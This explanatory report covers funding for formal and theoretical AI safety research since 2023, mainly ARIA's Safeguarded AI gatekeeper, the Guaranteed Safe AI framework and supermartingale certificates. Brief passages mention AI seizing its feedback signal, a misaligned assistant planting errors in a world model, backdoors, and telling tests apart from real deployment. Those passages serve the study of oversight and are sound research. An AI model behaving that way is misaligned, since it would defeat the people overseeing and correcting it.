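# New funding for formal and theoretical AI safety research since 2023

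## What theoretical and formal safety research was, and how it was funded by 2023

The alignment problem is how to build AI systems that behave as people intend. Developers have to state a goal in a form that a machine can optimise, and the stated goal tends to leave out part of what they meant. Even if the goal is stated well, the system may come to pursue a different one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a system rewarded through human feedback could score well by taking control of the feedback instead of doing what the humans wanted. By 2023 most new money and hiring for this problem went to experiments on existing models. From 2024 two British government bodies, and later private donors, put large sums into mathematical research instead.

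Empirical alignment work means training, testing or inspecting actual AI models. For example, researchers send a model thousands of prompts and count the bad answers, try to provoke it into misbehaving (red-teaming), or trace what the network computes internally (interpretability). In theoretical work, researchers define the AI system, its environment and what counts as harm, then work out what follows. Many researchers do both. Passing a set of tests doesn't establish how a model will behave in untested cases. A theorem can cover infinitely many cases, but it applies only to the system as the theorist defined it.

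### Three kinds of theory

**Agent foundations** is theory about the reasoning, goals and decisions of ideal agents, largely independent of how today's models are built. One problem is how an agent should reason about itself. Suppose an AI system acts only after proving that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule. It might reason that the successor is safe because it will act only on what it proves, and whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, blocks the step from "proved" to "true". If a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic proves "if P is provable from these axioms, then P is true", it also proves P itself. Axioms that proved this conditional for every P would therefore prove every P, including the false ones. So the agent cannot, by this route, fully trust a successor that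 reasons from the same axioms, and theorists have looked for weaker forms of trust that would be enough. None of this reasoning involves neural networks. Other work in agent foundations examines what separates an agent from its environment, or whether very different minds would settle on the same abstractions.

**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, satisfies a stated property in every case covered. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes balancing an electricity grid as one demonstration. The British grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Proving that a controller keeps the grid stable in every modelled case requires a world model (equations for how generators, lines and demand respond) and a specification, such as that the frequency never leaves the band from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz. Nobody can simulate infinitely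 many starting conditions one by one, but a proof can cover them all by identifying a set of states that includes every permitted start and no unsafe state, and that the controlled grid never leaves.

Where chance plays a part, the aim becomes a bound on probability. In simplified notation, Dalrymple's target is

for every C in I: P(the system behaves unsafely, starting from C) ≤ p

where I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions and p is the risk that society will accept. An ordinary safety evaluation also ends in a percentage, but it is an average over a sample of answers to a finite list of questions. The whole difference lies in the words "for every".

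**Theory of training and oversight** covers the procedures people use to shape a model and check its work. One such procedure is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. For example, the question might be whether a 10,000-line program has a security hole. The judge cannot read the whole program, but if one debater denies that there is a hole, the other can point to a single line, and the judge only has to check that line. Theorists specify the conditions under which an honest answer wins: how much the debaters can compute, how many turns they get, how much the judge can check and how often the judge errs.

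A second question is whether training would produce debaters that play that way. Resolution, an alignment research organisation founded in 2026, regards debate as useless if its safe equilibria exist in theory but practical training cannot reach them. This concern explains the interest in asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems that a procedure becomes safe enough once quantities such as data and training time are large enough. Such theorems exist for some reinforcement-learning algorithms (methods that learn from reward by trial and error), but not for neural networks. Mathematical accounts of how networks learn are also relevant to this question.

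### What a theorem about an AI system can establish

Every such theorem establishes that a property holds if the system and its surroundings are as described. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions.

Ordinary software shows how the condition can fail. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes three gaps. Tests may miss a run in which the program breaks its written requirement, the requirement may not capture what people wanted, and the model of the environment may not match the world. A sound proof closes the testing gap completely, and engineers have done this for real systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4 and software at Amazon Web Services. But the proof does not correct errors in the requirement or the model. In the grid example, an engineer might have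 entered the wrong response time for a gas plant or left out the possibility of a cyberattack, and a blackout could then occur even though the proof was valid.

A further difficulty with AI is that some of the things people most want to know have no adequate model to prove anything about. *AutoAssumption*, a November 2026 paper on finding better algorithms for running machine-learning systems, illustrates this. Its method relies on proofs in Lean, a language with a small trusted program that accepts only valid proofs. Such a proof can establish that one algorithm uses less memory than another, or that a text generator samples exactly from its target distribution. But how training unfolds, and whether a language model's answers are any good, depend on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands, so they can only be measured. Lean also doesn't check that the formal statement means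 what people in the field would take it to mean, so a person has to read it.

Critics have strongly challenged the reliance on world models. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that a proof relative to a world model leaves the problem unsolved, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. The speaker argues that the time would be better spent working out directly what could go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an August 2024 essay, adds that forecasts about real physical systems are always estimates. An estimate that a DNA-synthesis machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is far less useful than a guarantee that it never will, which some advocates of verification had seemed to promise.

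This objection seems right against a promise of zero failures in the physical world. It has less force against the definition from Dalrymple and colleagues, under which modellers can give a bound on the probability of harm and should err on the side of including too much. But the definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects that bear on safety. That is hard for a grid controller, and it is not clear how anyone would start to do it for a general-purpose assistant with internet access. The *Singapore Consensus* concedes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

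Testing rests on assumptions as well. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a human stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only until other drivers get used to such cars and start cutting in front of them. They also note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months. Testing would fail altogether if a model could distinguish a test from real use. The advantage of a proof is that someone has to write down its assumptions, which gives experimenters specific claims to check.

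How much this helps depends on the kind of theory. An asymptotic guarantee may not include a figure for how much data is "large enough". Resolution hopes to bring real training as close as possible to the conditions of its theorems, but accepts that those conditions may never strictly hold. The worry in agent foundations is that the ideal agent may not resemble any machine anyone builds, although designers can use an impossibility result, such as the one from Löb's theorem, to avoid an approach before there is a machine to test.

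### Money and people in 2023

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy, then probably the world's largest funder of AI safety, spent about $46 million in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. The safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together cost perhaps $32 million (range $19 million to $54 million), and the US National Science Foundation added $10 million. These totals do not separate theory from experiment, but the purposes of the new funding give a better idea of the balance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced $10 million in October 2023, primarily for red-teaming and evaluation. Two months later, OpenAI offered $10 million for technical work in areas including interpretability and using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

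At the end of 2023, a researcher writing as Gavin listed every alignment agenda he could find, with rough staff numbers. Fourteen of his theory entries, on subjects from the nature of agency to keeping AI systems open to correction, add up to fewer than fifty people, including eleven at Conjecture who worked on systems that emulate human reasoning. By comparison, he estimated that about 80 people worked on the most ambitious form of interpretability and more than 60 on testing models for dangerous capabilities. About 1,000 were adjusting models' outputs through human feedback and similar methods, though that figure includes a lot of ordinary product work.

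Grants for theory were small: $60,300 for a formal account of disempowerment, $269,200 for work on idealised goal-directed reasoning, and $145,000 for Timaeus, a group working on the mathematics of learning. Gavin's list has one large exception, "very roughly" £50 million from the British government for Dalrymple's plan to verify AI behaviour against a detailed world model.

Theory's share was small partly because researchers now had capable language models to experiment on. Theory, in Gavin's words, "used to be all we could do". With these models, a researcher could test an idea within days, whereas a theorist might spend years on a definition that turned out to be wrong. Theory had also produced few usable results. The Alignment Research Center's theory group, one of the best regarded, had published nothing in 2023 by the time he compiled his list. Even in 2026 Resolution, which has every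 reason to speak well of theory, judged that none of the non-profit groups pursuing it had yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier. Dalrymple reported that people commonly thought proven bounds on the behaviour of deployed systems were either impossible or too slow to be worth having.

The clearest statement from a funder came later. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation, which had dropped the name Open Philanthropy in November 2025, explains that by early 2025 better AI had made empirical safety work more tractable. It no longer saw a shortage of useful research paradigms, only of funding and talent. Its giving to technical safety went from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. (The match with the 2023 figure is a coincidence, since the earlier estimate counts AI safety more broadly.)

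### MIRI's change of strategy

The best-known organisation working on agent foundations was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky then concluded that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed".

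In January 2024 the new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in MIRI (2024) that the institute had decided during 2023 to put policy and public communication ahead of research, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023 its researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that technical programmes would continue at a lower priority than policy and communication. One contributor dissented in a footnote to the January post, arguing that the institute had a greater comparative advantage in research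 over the medium to long term.

Agent foundations lost ground in part because MIRI, its leading institution, stopped believing that any technical work would be finished soon enough. MIRI had not concluded that experimental research was more promising. It thought that most of the alignment field, experimenters included, was working on questions beside the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. A shortage of money does not look like the main cause either, because two cryptocurrency donors had given the institute almost $20 million in 2021, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

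### The main funds, 2024 to 2026

- **February 2024:** the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) publishes its plan for Safeguarded AI, with the budget in the title of ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*.
- **Early 2025:** Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offers roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research.
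- **Summer 2025:** the UK AI Security Institute announces the Alignment Project, with typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million under the terms of the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.
- **February 2026:** the Alignment Project reaches £27 million for some 60 projects, the figures in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.
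- **2026:** Resolution sets out to raise an initial $100–150 million for theory and experiments done with AI assistance.

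## ARIA's 2024 plan for AI systems with proven safety bounds

ARIA, a British public agency that funds research too speculative for most other funders, backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", had done technical research on AI safety. As programme director, he designed the programme and was responsible for choosing its projects. Under the original plan, the programme would end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as grid balancing, where an AI system with a proven limit on its risk would outperform existing operations in a use worth billions of pounds. ARIA has since changed the plan a good deal, and Dalrymple has become the programme's technical adviser.

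### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple first discusses evaluations and red-teaming, after which developers release a model if they have found few enough unsafe answers, or none. Both methods can reveal dangers, but neither covers prompts that nobody tried. Users also write software that repeatedly calls a model and feeds its answers back in as new questions, which multiplies the situations a tester would have to cover.

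Suppose engineers want to show that a grid controller causes harm in fewer than one run in 10,000. About 30,000 independent simulated runs without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence, since a controller that failed on average once in 10,000 runs would complete that many without a failure only about 5% of the time. Running that many simulations is quite feasible, but the result holds only if real conditions resemble the simulated ones, and an attacker will look for conditions the simulations missed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which someone gives a model a backdoor that testers cannot find without solving a hard cryptographic problem.

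Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridges to argue for bounds that cover every modelled condition. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison favours theory over trial and error, but it is weaker support for proofs, because bridge engineers mostly rely on calculation with a generous safety margin.

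### How the gatekeeper works

Under the gatekeeper procedure, developers deploy an AI system only with a checked proof that it meets a safety specification. Dalrymple would use several copies of a frontier model to carry out the procedure, each trained for a different task.

1. AI assistants help experts to write a world model of the grid. One assistant might question engineers while others extract equations from scientific papers or fit parameters to sensor data.
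2. Another assistant helps the people whom the grid affects to agree on what counts as unsafe and how much risk they will accept, and turns their answer into a formal specification.
3. People audit every change to the world model and the specification, as programmers review changes to shared code.
4. An AI system trains a controller, both to run the grid well and to be easy to verify. If the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, that situation goes back into the training data.
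5. An AI system searches for a proof certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification in every case the world model covers.
6. A proof checker accepts or rejects the certificate. After a rejection the developers return to training or to the search, and after an acceptance they may deploy the controller.

Dalrymple would limit the assistants that write the world model to roughly human ability, so that people can follow what they write. The controller and the proof search could be far beyond human ability, because the checker's result does not depend on where a proof came from. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a checker in a few hundred lines of code, and that they need to understand only those lines.

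The world model has no such protection. If the auditors miss a wrong equation, whether it was an honest mistake or planted by a misaligned assistant, the rest of the procedure can produce a valid proof that doesn't apply to the real grid. The procedure therefore depends heavily on the human review in step 3.

Some of the protection comes after deployment, when monitoring software compares incoming data with the world model. If the grid's frequency falls faster than any modelled fault could explain, the operators know that the proof may no longer apply. They cannot switch the controller off, since the grid needs one, so Dalrymple proposes a backup controller that gives up efficiency for safety, for example by starting reserve plants early and cutting off some customers.

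In one version, the verifier checks each action of the main controller before it takes effect. It must certify that the backup could still very probably bring the grid into a safe state after the action. If it can't certify this in time, the backup takes over, and the previous check has shown that the backup can recover from the present state. The grid starts in a recoverable state and every permitted action leads to another one, so by induction the grid stays recoverable, apart from the small probabilities of failure that the verifier allows at each step. This argument doesn't require anyone to work out why the main controller chose an action.

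### A specification of harm

Dalrymple gives an example of what a specification might look like. In slightly simplified notation, it is

P over ω ∼ Ω [ there is a person v such that Harmed(v, AI, ω) and not Harmed(v, nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

There must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that anyone is harmed who would not have been if the AI had done nothing.

The symbol ω stands for one way all the unknowns could turn out, such as which power line a storm brings down and when people put their kettles on. Ω is the probability distribution over these possibilities. For each ω, the world model computes two histories, one with the AI in control and one with the AI doing nothing. "Harmed" is true of a person who comes to harm in a given history. The limit of 10⁻⁴ applies to the whole population together, so it is much stricter than a limit of 10⁻⁴ for each person.

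Under the specification, benefits to some people do not cancel harm to others. Suppose that during a storm the AI cuts power to one town to save another, and a patient on a home ventilator dies in the first town. That storm counts against the AI even if ten patients in the second town would otherwise have died. But a death the AI could have prevented does not count against it if the person would also have died had the AI done nothing.

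Whether the formula rules out a bad controller depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means leaving the grid with no controller, the grid would soon collapse and almost everyone would be harmed. Even a terrible AI controller could then satisfy the formula, because it could harm very few people who would otherwise have been safe. The modellers would have to compare the AI with something sensible, such as the present human operators.

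Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a definition of harm that makes part of this choice explicit. Under this definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of welfare and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. People still have to choose the default, which is a moral decision as much as a technical one. The researchers write that applying the definition in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

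The formula also doesn't specify what length of time it covers. If the limit of 10⁻⁴ applied to each hour, and the hours were independent, a controller at the limit would have about a 58% chance of harming someone within a year. The same limit would be very strict if it applied to a whole year.

### The three technical areas

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each aimed at a common reason for thinking that the plan would fail.

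The "scaffolding" area was a response to the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Its researchers would develop a language for world models, specifications and proofs, along with software that experts without mathematical training could use. Models from different fields would fit together so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a power grid model. The work would be open-source, partly because rival companies or governments might one day want to check each other's certificates.

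The machine-learning area was a response to the claim that a provably safe system could never compete with ordinary AI. Researchers would train a controller for a complex simulated system and prove a bound on its risk. The controller would have to do better than ones without such a proof, both in normal operation and when things went wrong.

Dalrymple wanted the applications area to address the worry that nobody would use these systems even if they worked. Two to four teams would develop them for particular industries, and at least one organisation would put one into use. He looked for problems that scientists already understood, that were not chaotic, and that were difficult mainly because they had so many components. This was a reasonable way to get a first demonstration, but it selected the cases in which a good world model is easiest to write. Success with a power grid would therefore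 be little evidence that the approach could work for an AI system whose surroundings nobody knows how to model.

ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* describes a planned £18 million grant to one UK organisation for machine learning, about 30% of the programme's budget. Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director, would support the organisation. It would train AI to write world models, reason with them, verify plans against a specification and produce controllers that meet it.

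The plan called for only one organisation, largely for security reasons, because a method for making AI reliably satisfy any specification would also work for someone with a malicious specification. Dalrymple expected the organisation to keep most of its inventions as trade secrets and its board to control every release. Dalrymple's June 2025 call for proposals ruled out companies and universities as hosts, though either could set up a separate non-profit. Applicants also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other sources. The winner was to do the work in 2026 and 2027, but ARIA later cancelled the area.

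### Why rivals might agree to wait

Besides safer power grids, Dalrymple hoped for a consensus that powerful AI should be used only behind gatekeepers, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes as the programme's original aim. Developers would follow this rule until AI systems used this way had made the world safe enough against rogue AI. A company that waited to use unconstrained AI might lose to one that didn't, but Dalrymple argued that waiting could still be rational if it took less than 15 years and if the permitted systems earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn in the meantime.

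The argument rests on a game with two players, each of whom either waits or races. An AI catastrophe is worth 0 to both, and winning with unconstrained AI that turns out well is worth 1. Dalrymple assumes that

- unconstrained AI leads to catastrophe with probability 50%, and the safe design with probability 0.6%;
- a player who waits while the other races has a 5% chance of winning anyway;
- the loser to an unconstrained rival keeps 10% of the winner's value if there is no catastrophe, whereas under the safe design the loser gets at least 99% of what the winner gets;
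- each year of delay reduces the value of income by the US interest rate of the time, 5.33%.

If the wait lasts T years and the safe systems earn a fraction α₀ of the full income during it, the players keep a fraction

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T, with γ = 1/1.0533

of the total value. For a wait of 10 years with 16.9% of the income, α is about 0.66. The expected payoffs to a player are then:

| | The other player waits | The other player races |
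|---|---|---|
| **This player waits** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **This player races** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Mutual waiting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone, because a player who switched to racing would drop from 0.66 to 0.51. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a player who stopped alone would drop from 0.28 to 0.08. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Even if the programme succeeded completely, each player would still need to trust that the other was really waiting.

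The thresholds come from comparing two payoffs: racing against someone who waits brings almost the whole prize about half the time, while waiting together brings α almost for certain. With Dalrymple's numbers, cooperation is an equilibrium if α is above about 0.505. The wait can therefore last up to 13.1 years if the safe systems earn nothing, or 14.2 years if they earn 5%. At 15 years they would have to earn about 8.6%, so the limits in the text are slightly generous. Cooperation thus depends mostly on the length of the delay. Dalrymple thought that people expected 30 years of research and 3% of the income, which would make both players prefer to race. He hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%.

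The result is very sensitive to the assumed chance of catastrophe. Dalrymple chose 50% as the least confident way to divide probability between two outcomes, rather than estimating it from evidence. If the players put the chance at 20%, the longest acceptable wait with 5% of the income falls from 14.2 years to about 4.3, and at 10% it is under two years. Greater impatience also shortens the wait, to about 7.7 years with a 50% chance of catastrophe and a 10% discount rate. In the 10-year case in the table, racing remains an equilibrium unless the players put the chance of catastrophe above roughly 93%.

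The game also has only two identical players, who hold the same beliefs and choose once. It does support the claim that if the leading developers and governments already thought catastrophe was about as likely as not, a delay of around a decade could be in their own interest. Persuading them to delay would then mostly mean convincing them that the danger is that high, and research on gatekeepers would provide little evidence about that.

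### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

In May 2024 Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, placed the gatekeeper in a wider family of approaches that they called guaranteed safe AI. They define such a system as having four parts: a policy π, which chooses actions; a world model m; a specification ψ, which assigns the policy in that model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm; and a verifier, which calculates or bounds ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the result falls in a range that society permits.

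The world model may supply a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For instance, engineers may know how often a gas plant breaks down but have no sensible probability for what a saboteur will do. They can then list the saboteur's possible actions and require the guarantee to hold for each of them. The same method can cover ordinary human behaviour, which nobody can predict exactly.

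Each component comes in weaker and stronger versions, which the co-authors arrange in numbered levels.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect (level 1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (level 3) | No model, because the specification covers all possible worlds (level 5) |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges (level 1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (level 3) | Everything that people might want, in all contexts (level 7) |
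| Verifier | Ad hoc tests (level 1) | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever (level 6) | A proven bound with a proof that people can read (level 10) |

For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and his co-authors want a verifier at level 8 or above, which at least tells users how much it has left uncovered after a finite time. In a later 2024 revision of the ARIA plan, Dalrymple also accepted level 7, where the risk estimate becomes correct only as computation grows without limit, as long as the method also actively searched for the worst cases. This allowed more kinds of machine learning, but a grid operator with a level 7 estimate would not know how far it was from the true risk at deployment.

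The framework's examples vary widely in difficulty. One is translating a program from C into Rust with a proof that it still does the same thing. The "world" in that case is little more than the program's possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Another is an AI system that stabilises the Earth's climate without damaging ecosystems. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend continuing with tests while the stronger methods develop. They expect the cost of guarantees to fall because developers could reuse a specification and its tools across systems.

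### Objections and replies

**Harm is hard to define.** To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, developers would need a world model that includes a good deal of the user's life, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, tends to stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it.

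Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to safety also have to state what the AI should aim for, and that this is often easier to do for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. This is a good answer for cars and power grids, but for a general-purpose assistant it shows only that other approaches have the same problem. People could also trust a certificate based on a poor definition more than they should.

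**World models cannot be proved true.** Andrew Dickson argued this in an August 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. He observes that no physical machine comes with the kind of guarantee advocates describe, although a drone that provably could not crash would be very valuable. Engineers used formal verification on the landing system of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. The proofs ruled out certain design errors in the onboard computing but did not cover the descent itself or a faulty transistor. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission.

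Biology is harder still. One proposal in the framework is an AI system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a human body, perhaps for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection and likens the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

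The reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of complete. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an easier goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Engineers could prove this without simulating the human body. The guarantee would not cover new pathogens, though, and a machine that refused every unfamiliar sequence would be of little use for research. Dickson seems to be right about the ambitious proposal, but the objection does not defeat the modest one, which would be worth having.

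Uncertainty about the model also limits the final safety bound. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a grid controller that acts once a second, keeping the model's contribution to the risk below 10⁻⁴ for one day requires an ε of about one in a billion. Confirming such a low rate by observation alone would take some 80 years of data without an error. The modellers would instead have to make the model allow for more than they expect to happen, and some of the confidence would still rest on judgement.

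A more ambitious reply is that the existence of dangerous AI would show that good world models are possible, since an AI could hardly carry out complicated plans reliably without one. But such a model might exist only inside a network that nobody can read, whereas the gatekeeper needs one that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that readability and accuracy may conflict when the model has to include human beings. Allowing for a wide range of human behaviour avoids this conflict, but it means rejecting controllers that would have been safe.

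Steve Omohundro, a co-author, replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of the matter in everyday life, and that engineers can design new systems for verification instead of verifying existing ones. He also cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. It now does, so finding proofs is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. But Dickson's doubts were mainly about modelling. Someone still has to measure the state of a particular cell or power station, because it can't be worked out from the laws of physics alone.

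**The proof may describe a different machine from the one in use.** Dickson points out that a person using a chatbot over the internet has no way to confirm that it is the system the certificate covers. Even with a machine in the same room, an inspector would have to rule out manufacturing faults and hidden changes. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys in response. Dickson expects that continuous physical inspection would also be necessary, and that AI companies would resist it. The problem is manageable for a grid operator that owns its equipment, but much more serious for an agreement between rivals, because each would rely on certificates for machines in the other's buildings.

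Large neural networks are hard to verify. The computation needed to check a network's behaviour on every possible input can grow exponentially. The gatekeeper avoids some of this difficulty because developers can train a smaller controller for one task, replace parts of the network with ordinary code, or verify each action just before it happens. Verifying each action requires a fast enough verifier and a safe backup, and a grid can plausibly have both.

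*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but describes this approach as uncompetitive if it is meant to replace generally capable AI. Dalrymple's applications were a sensible place to test that view, because a certified grid controller has to beat only the existing methods of running a grid, whereas a certified assistant would have to compete with frontier models.

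## The mathematics ARIA paid for in 2024 and 2025

The gatekeeper plan required a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. In April 2024 Dalrymple offered up to £3.5 million for a first year of work on the theory of such a language. He started with this work because most of the programme depended on its progress.

Dalrymple wanted the language to describe differential equations, games between several players and even large language models. It should combine known probabilities with events to which nobody can assign a probability. If one part of a model changed, only the matching part of the proof should need redoing. The language should also handle a neural network of around 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. He hoped for something as influential as Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which led to the database language SQL.

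He did not expect any one applicant to do all of this. Each team was to pick a plausibly critical problem, define success precisely enough to write it in a proof assistant such as Lean, and explain what it would have done differently without ARIA's money. The teams' work was meant to lead to a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. One lead author would deliver it in a second phase, which had an estimated budget of £1.9 million and was due to end in September 2026.

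In its call, ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but Dalrymple funded 22 projects. An even split of £3.5 million would have given each about £160,000, though the actual awards seem to have varied widely. The three awards listed in the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* were £682,000 for Sam Staton's two-year project, £234,000 for Alessandro Abate's and £85,000 for Nobuko Yoshida's.

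The projects overlap, so any grouping is rough. About half develop languages for composing models. These mostly use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine, and often string diagrams, in which boxes joined by wires stand for equations. Six are mainly about probability, including cases where the odds are unknown. Four are about certificates or the verification of systems that contain neural networks. Only one, led by Vanessa Kosoy, is in learning theory.

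### Supermartingale certificates

Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham led a project on supermartingale certificates, which bound the probability that a system affected by chance ever does something unsafe. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, such as a gambler's money in a casino with no favourable bets.

Suppose a disturbance in a power network has size x, which starts at 1. At each step, x is multiplied by 1.2 or 0.4, with equal chance. A value of 100 or more is unsafe. How likely is x to reach 100, however long the network runs?

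One certificate is the function V(x) = x²/10,000. A checker has to confirm two things.

1. While x is below 100, the expected value of V does not rise. On average x² is multiplied by (1.2² + 0.4²)/2 = (1.44 + 0.16)/2 = 0.8 at each step, so V falls.
2. V is at least 1 in every unsafe state. It is, because 100²/10,000 = 1.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most the starting value of V, here 1 in 10,000. For the same reason, a gambler in the casino who starts with a ten-thousandth of a pound and never gets a favourable bet has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever holding a whole pound. If the chance were higher, the gambler's expected holdings would exceed the starting amount.

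This check takes a few multiplications and covers unlimited time. By comparison, the 30,000 or so simulated runs needed to test for a risk of 10⁻⁴ would all be of finite length. But somebody first has to think of x², and other powers of x give different results:

| Certificate | Average factor per step | Bound on the risk | Largest upward factor for which it stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/100 | 0.8 | 10⁻² | 1.60 |
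| (x/100)² | 0.8 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.35 |
| (x/100)³ | 0.896 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.24 |
| (x/100)⁴ | 1.05 | none | 1.18 |

The cube gives a bound a hundred times tighter than the square does. The fourth power fails because its expected value rises. The bound it would have given, 10⁻⁸, is false because 26 upward steps in a row take x past 100, and the chance of that alone is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The power 3.7 narrowly passes and gives a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁸, within a factor of three of the true probability. A certificate can therefore fail for a safe system, or be valid but greatly overstate the risk.

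The last column of the table matters most for safety. Suppose the engineers measured the upward factor as 1.2 but it is actually 1.5. The average factor for x² is then (2.25 + 0.16)/2 = 1.205, so the certificate is invalid. The bound is also wrong, because twelve upward steps now take x past 100, and the chance of that is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The true risk is between 0.1% and 0.3%, at least ten times the certified limit. The plain certificate x/100 still holds, with an average factor of 0.95, but it only limits the risk to 1%. In this example, the certificates with tighter bounds tolerate less error in the world model.

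Data from the running system might reveal such an error. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents a way to detect violations of a certificate during operation while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set limit. The method worked on a range of simulated control tasks. The paper leaves the system's response to an alarm for future work, and Dalrymple's backup controller would be one option.

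Harold Kushner published the basic rule in 1965. Giacobbe's project aimed to extend it to specifications about the order and repetition of events, such as "after every disturbance, the frequency eventually returns to normal". *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) had already provided certificates for such specifications, but they could only prove that a system satisfies them with probability 1, which few real systems do.

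*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025), which credits ARIA, removes this restriction by splitting the problem in two. One certificate shows that the system stays in some region of states with probability at least p. Another shows that a system which stays there satisfies the specification with probability 1. Together they prove that the system satisfies the specification with probability at least p. The paper also proves that a suitable region always exists for properties of the long run (those that do not depend on any finite beginning), with an arbitrarily small loss of accuracy.

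Such a region can be hard to find even when it exists. Their software looks for certificates among polynomials of a chosen degree. In one test, a number starts at 10 and at each step goes up by one with probability 51% or down by one with probability 49%. The true chance that it ever reaches zero is about 67.0%. A search with quadratic polynomials took nine seconds and proved only that the chance is at least 38.0%. Fifth-degree polynomials raised the lower bound to 62.1%, but the search took 88 seconds. The software could also choose a controller's settings to achieve a required probability, which took less than 13 seconds in each of five tests.

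The number in these tests can take infinitely many values, so the standard tools for finite systems don't work. The tests are otherwise very small, with specifications about a single variable, whereas a national grid has thousands of variables. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that the computations are demanding and that pursuing arbitrarily tight bounds is often impractical.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

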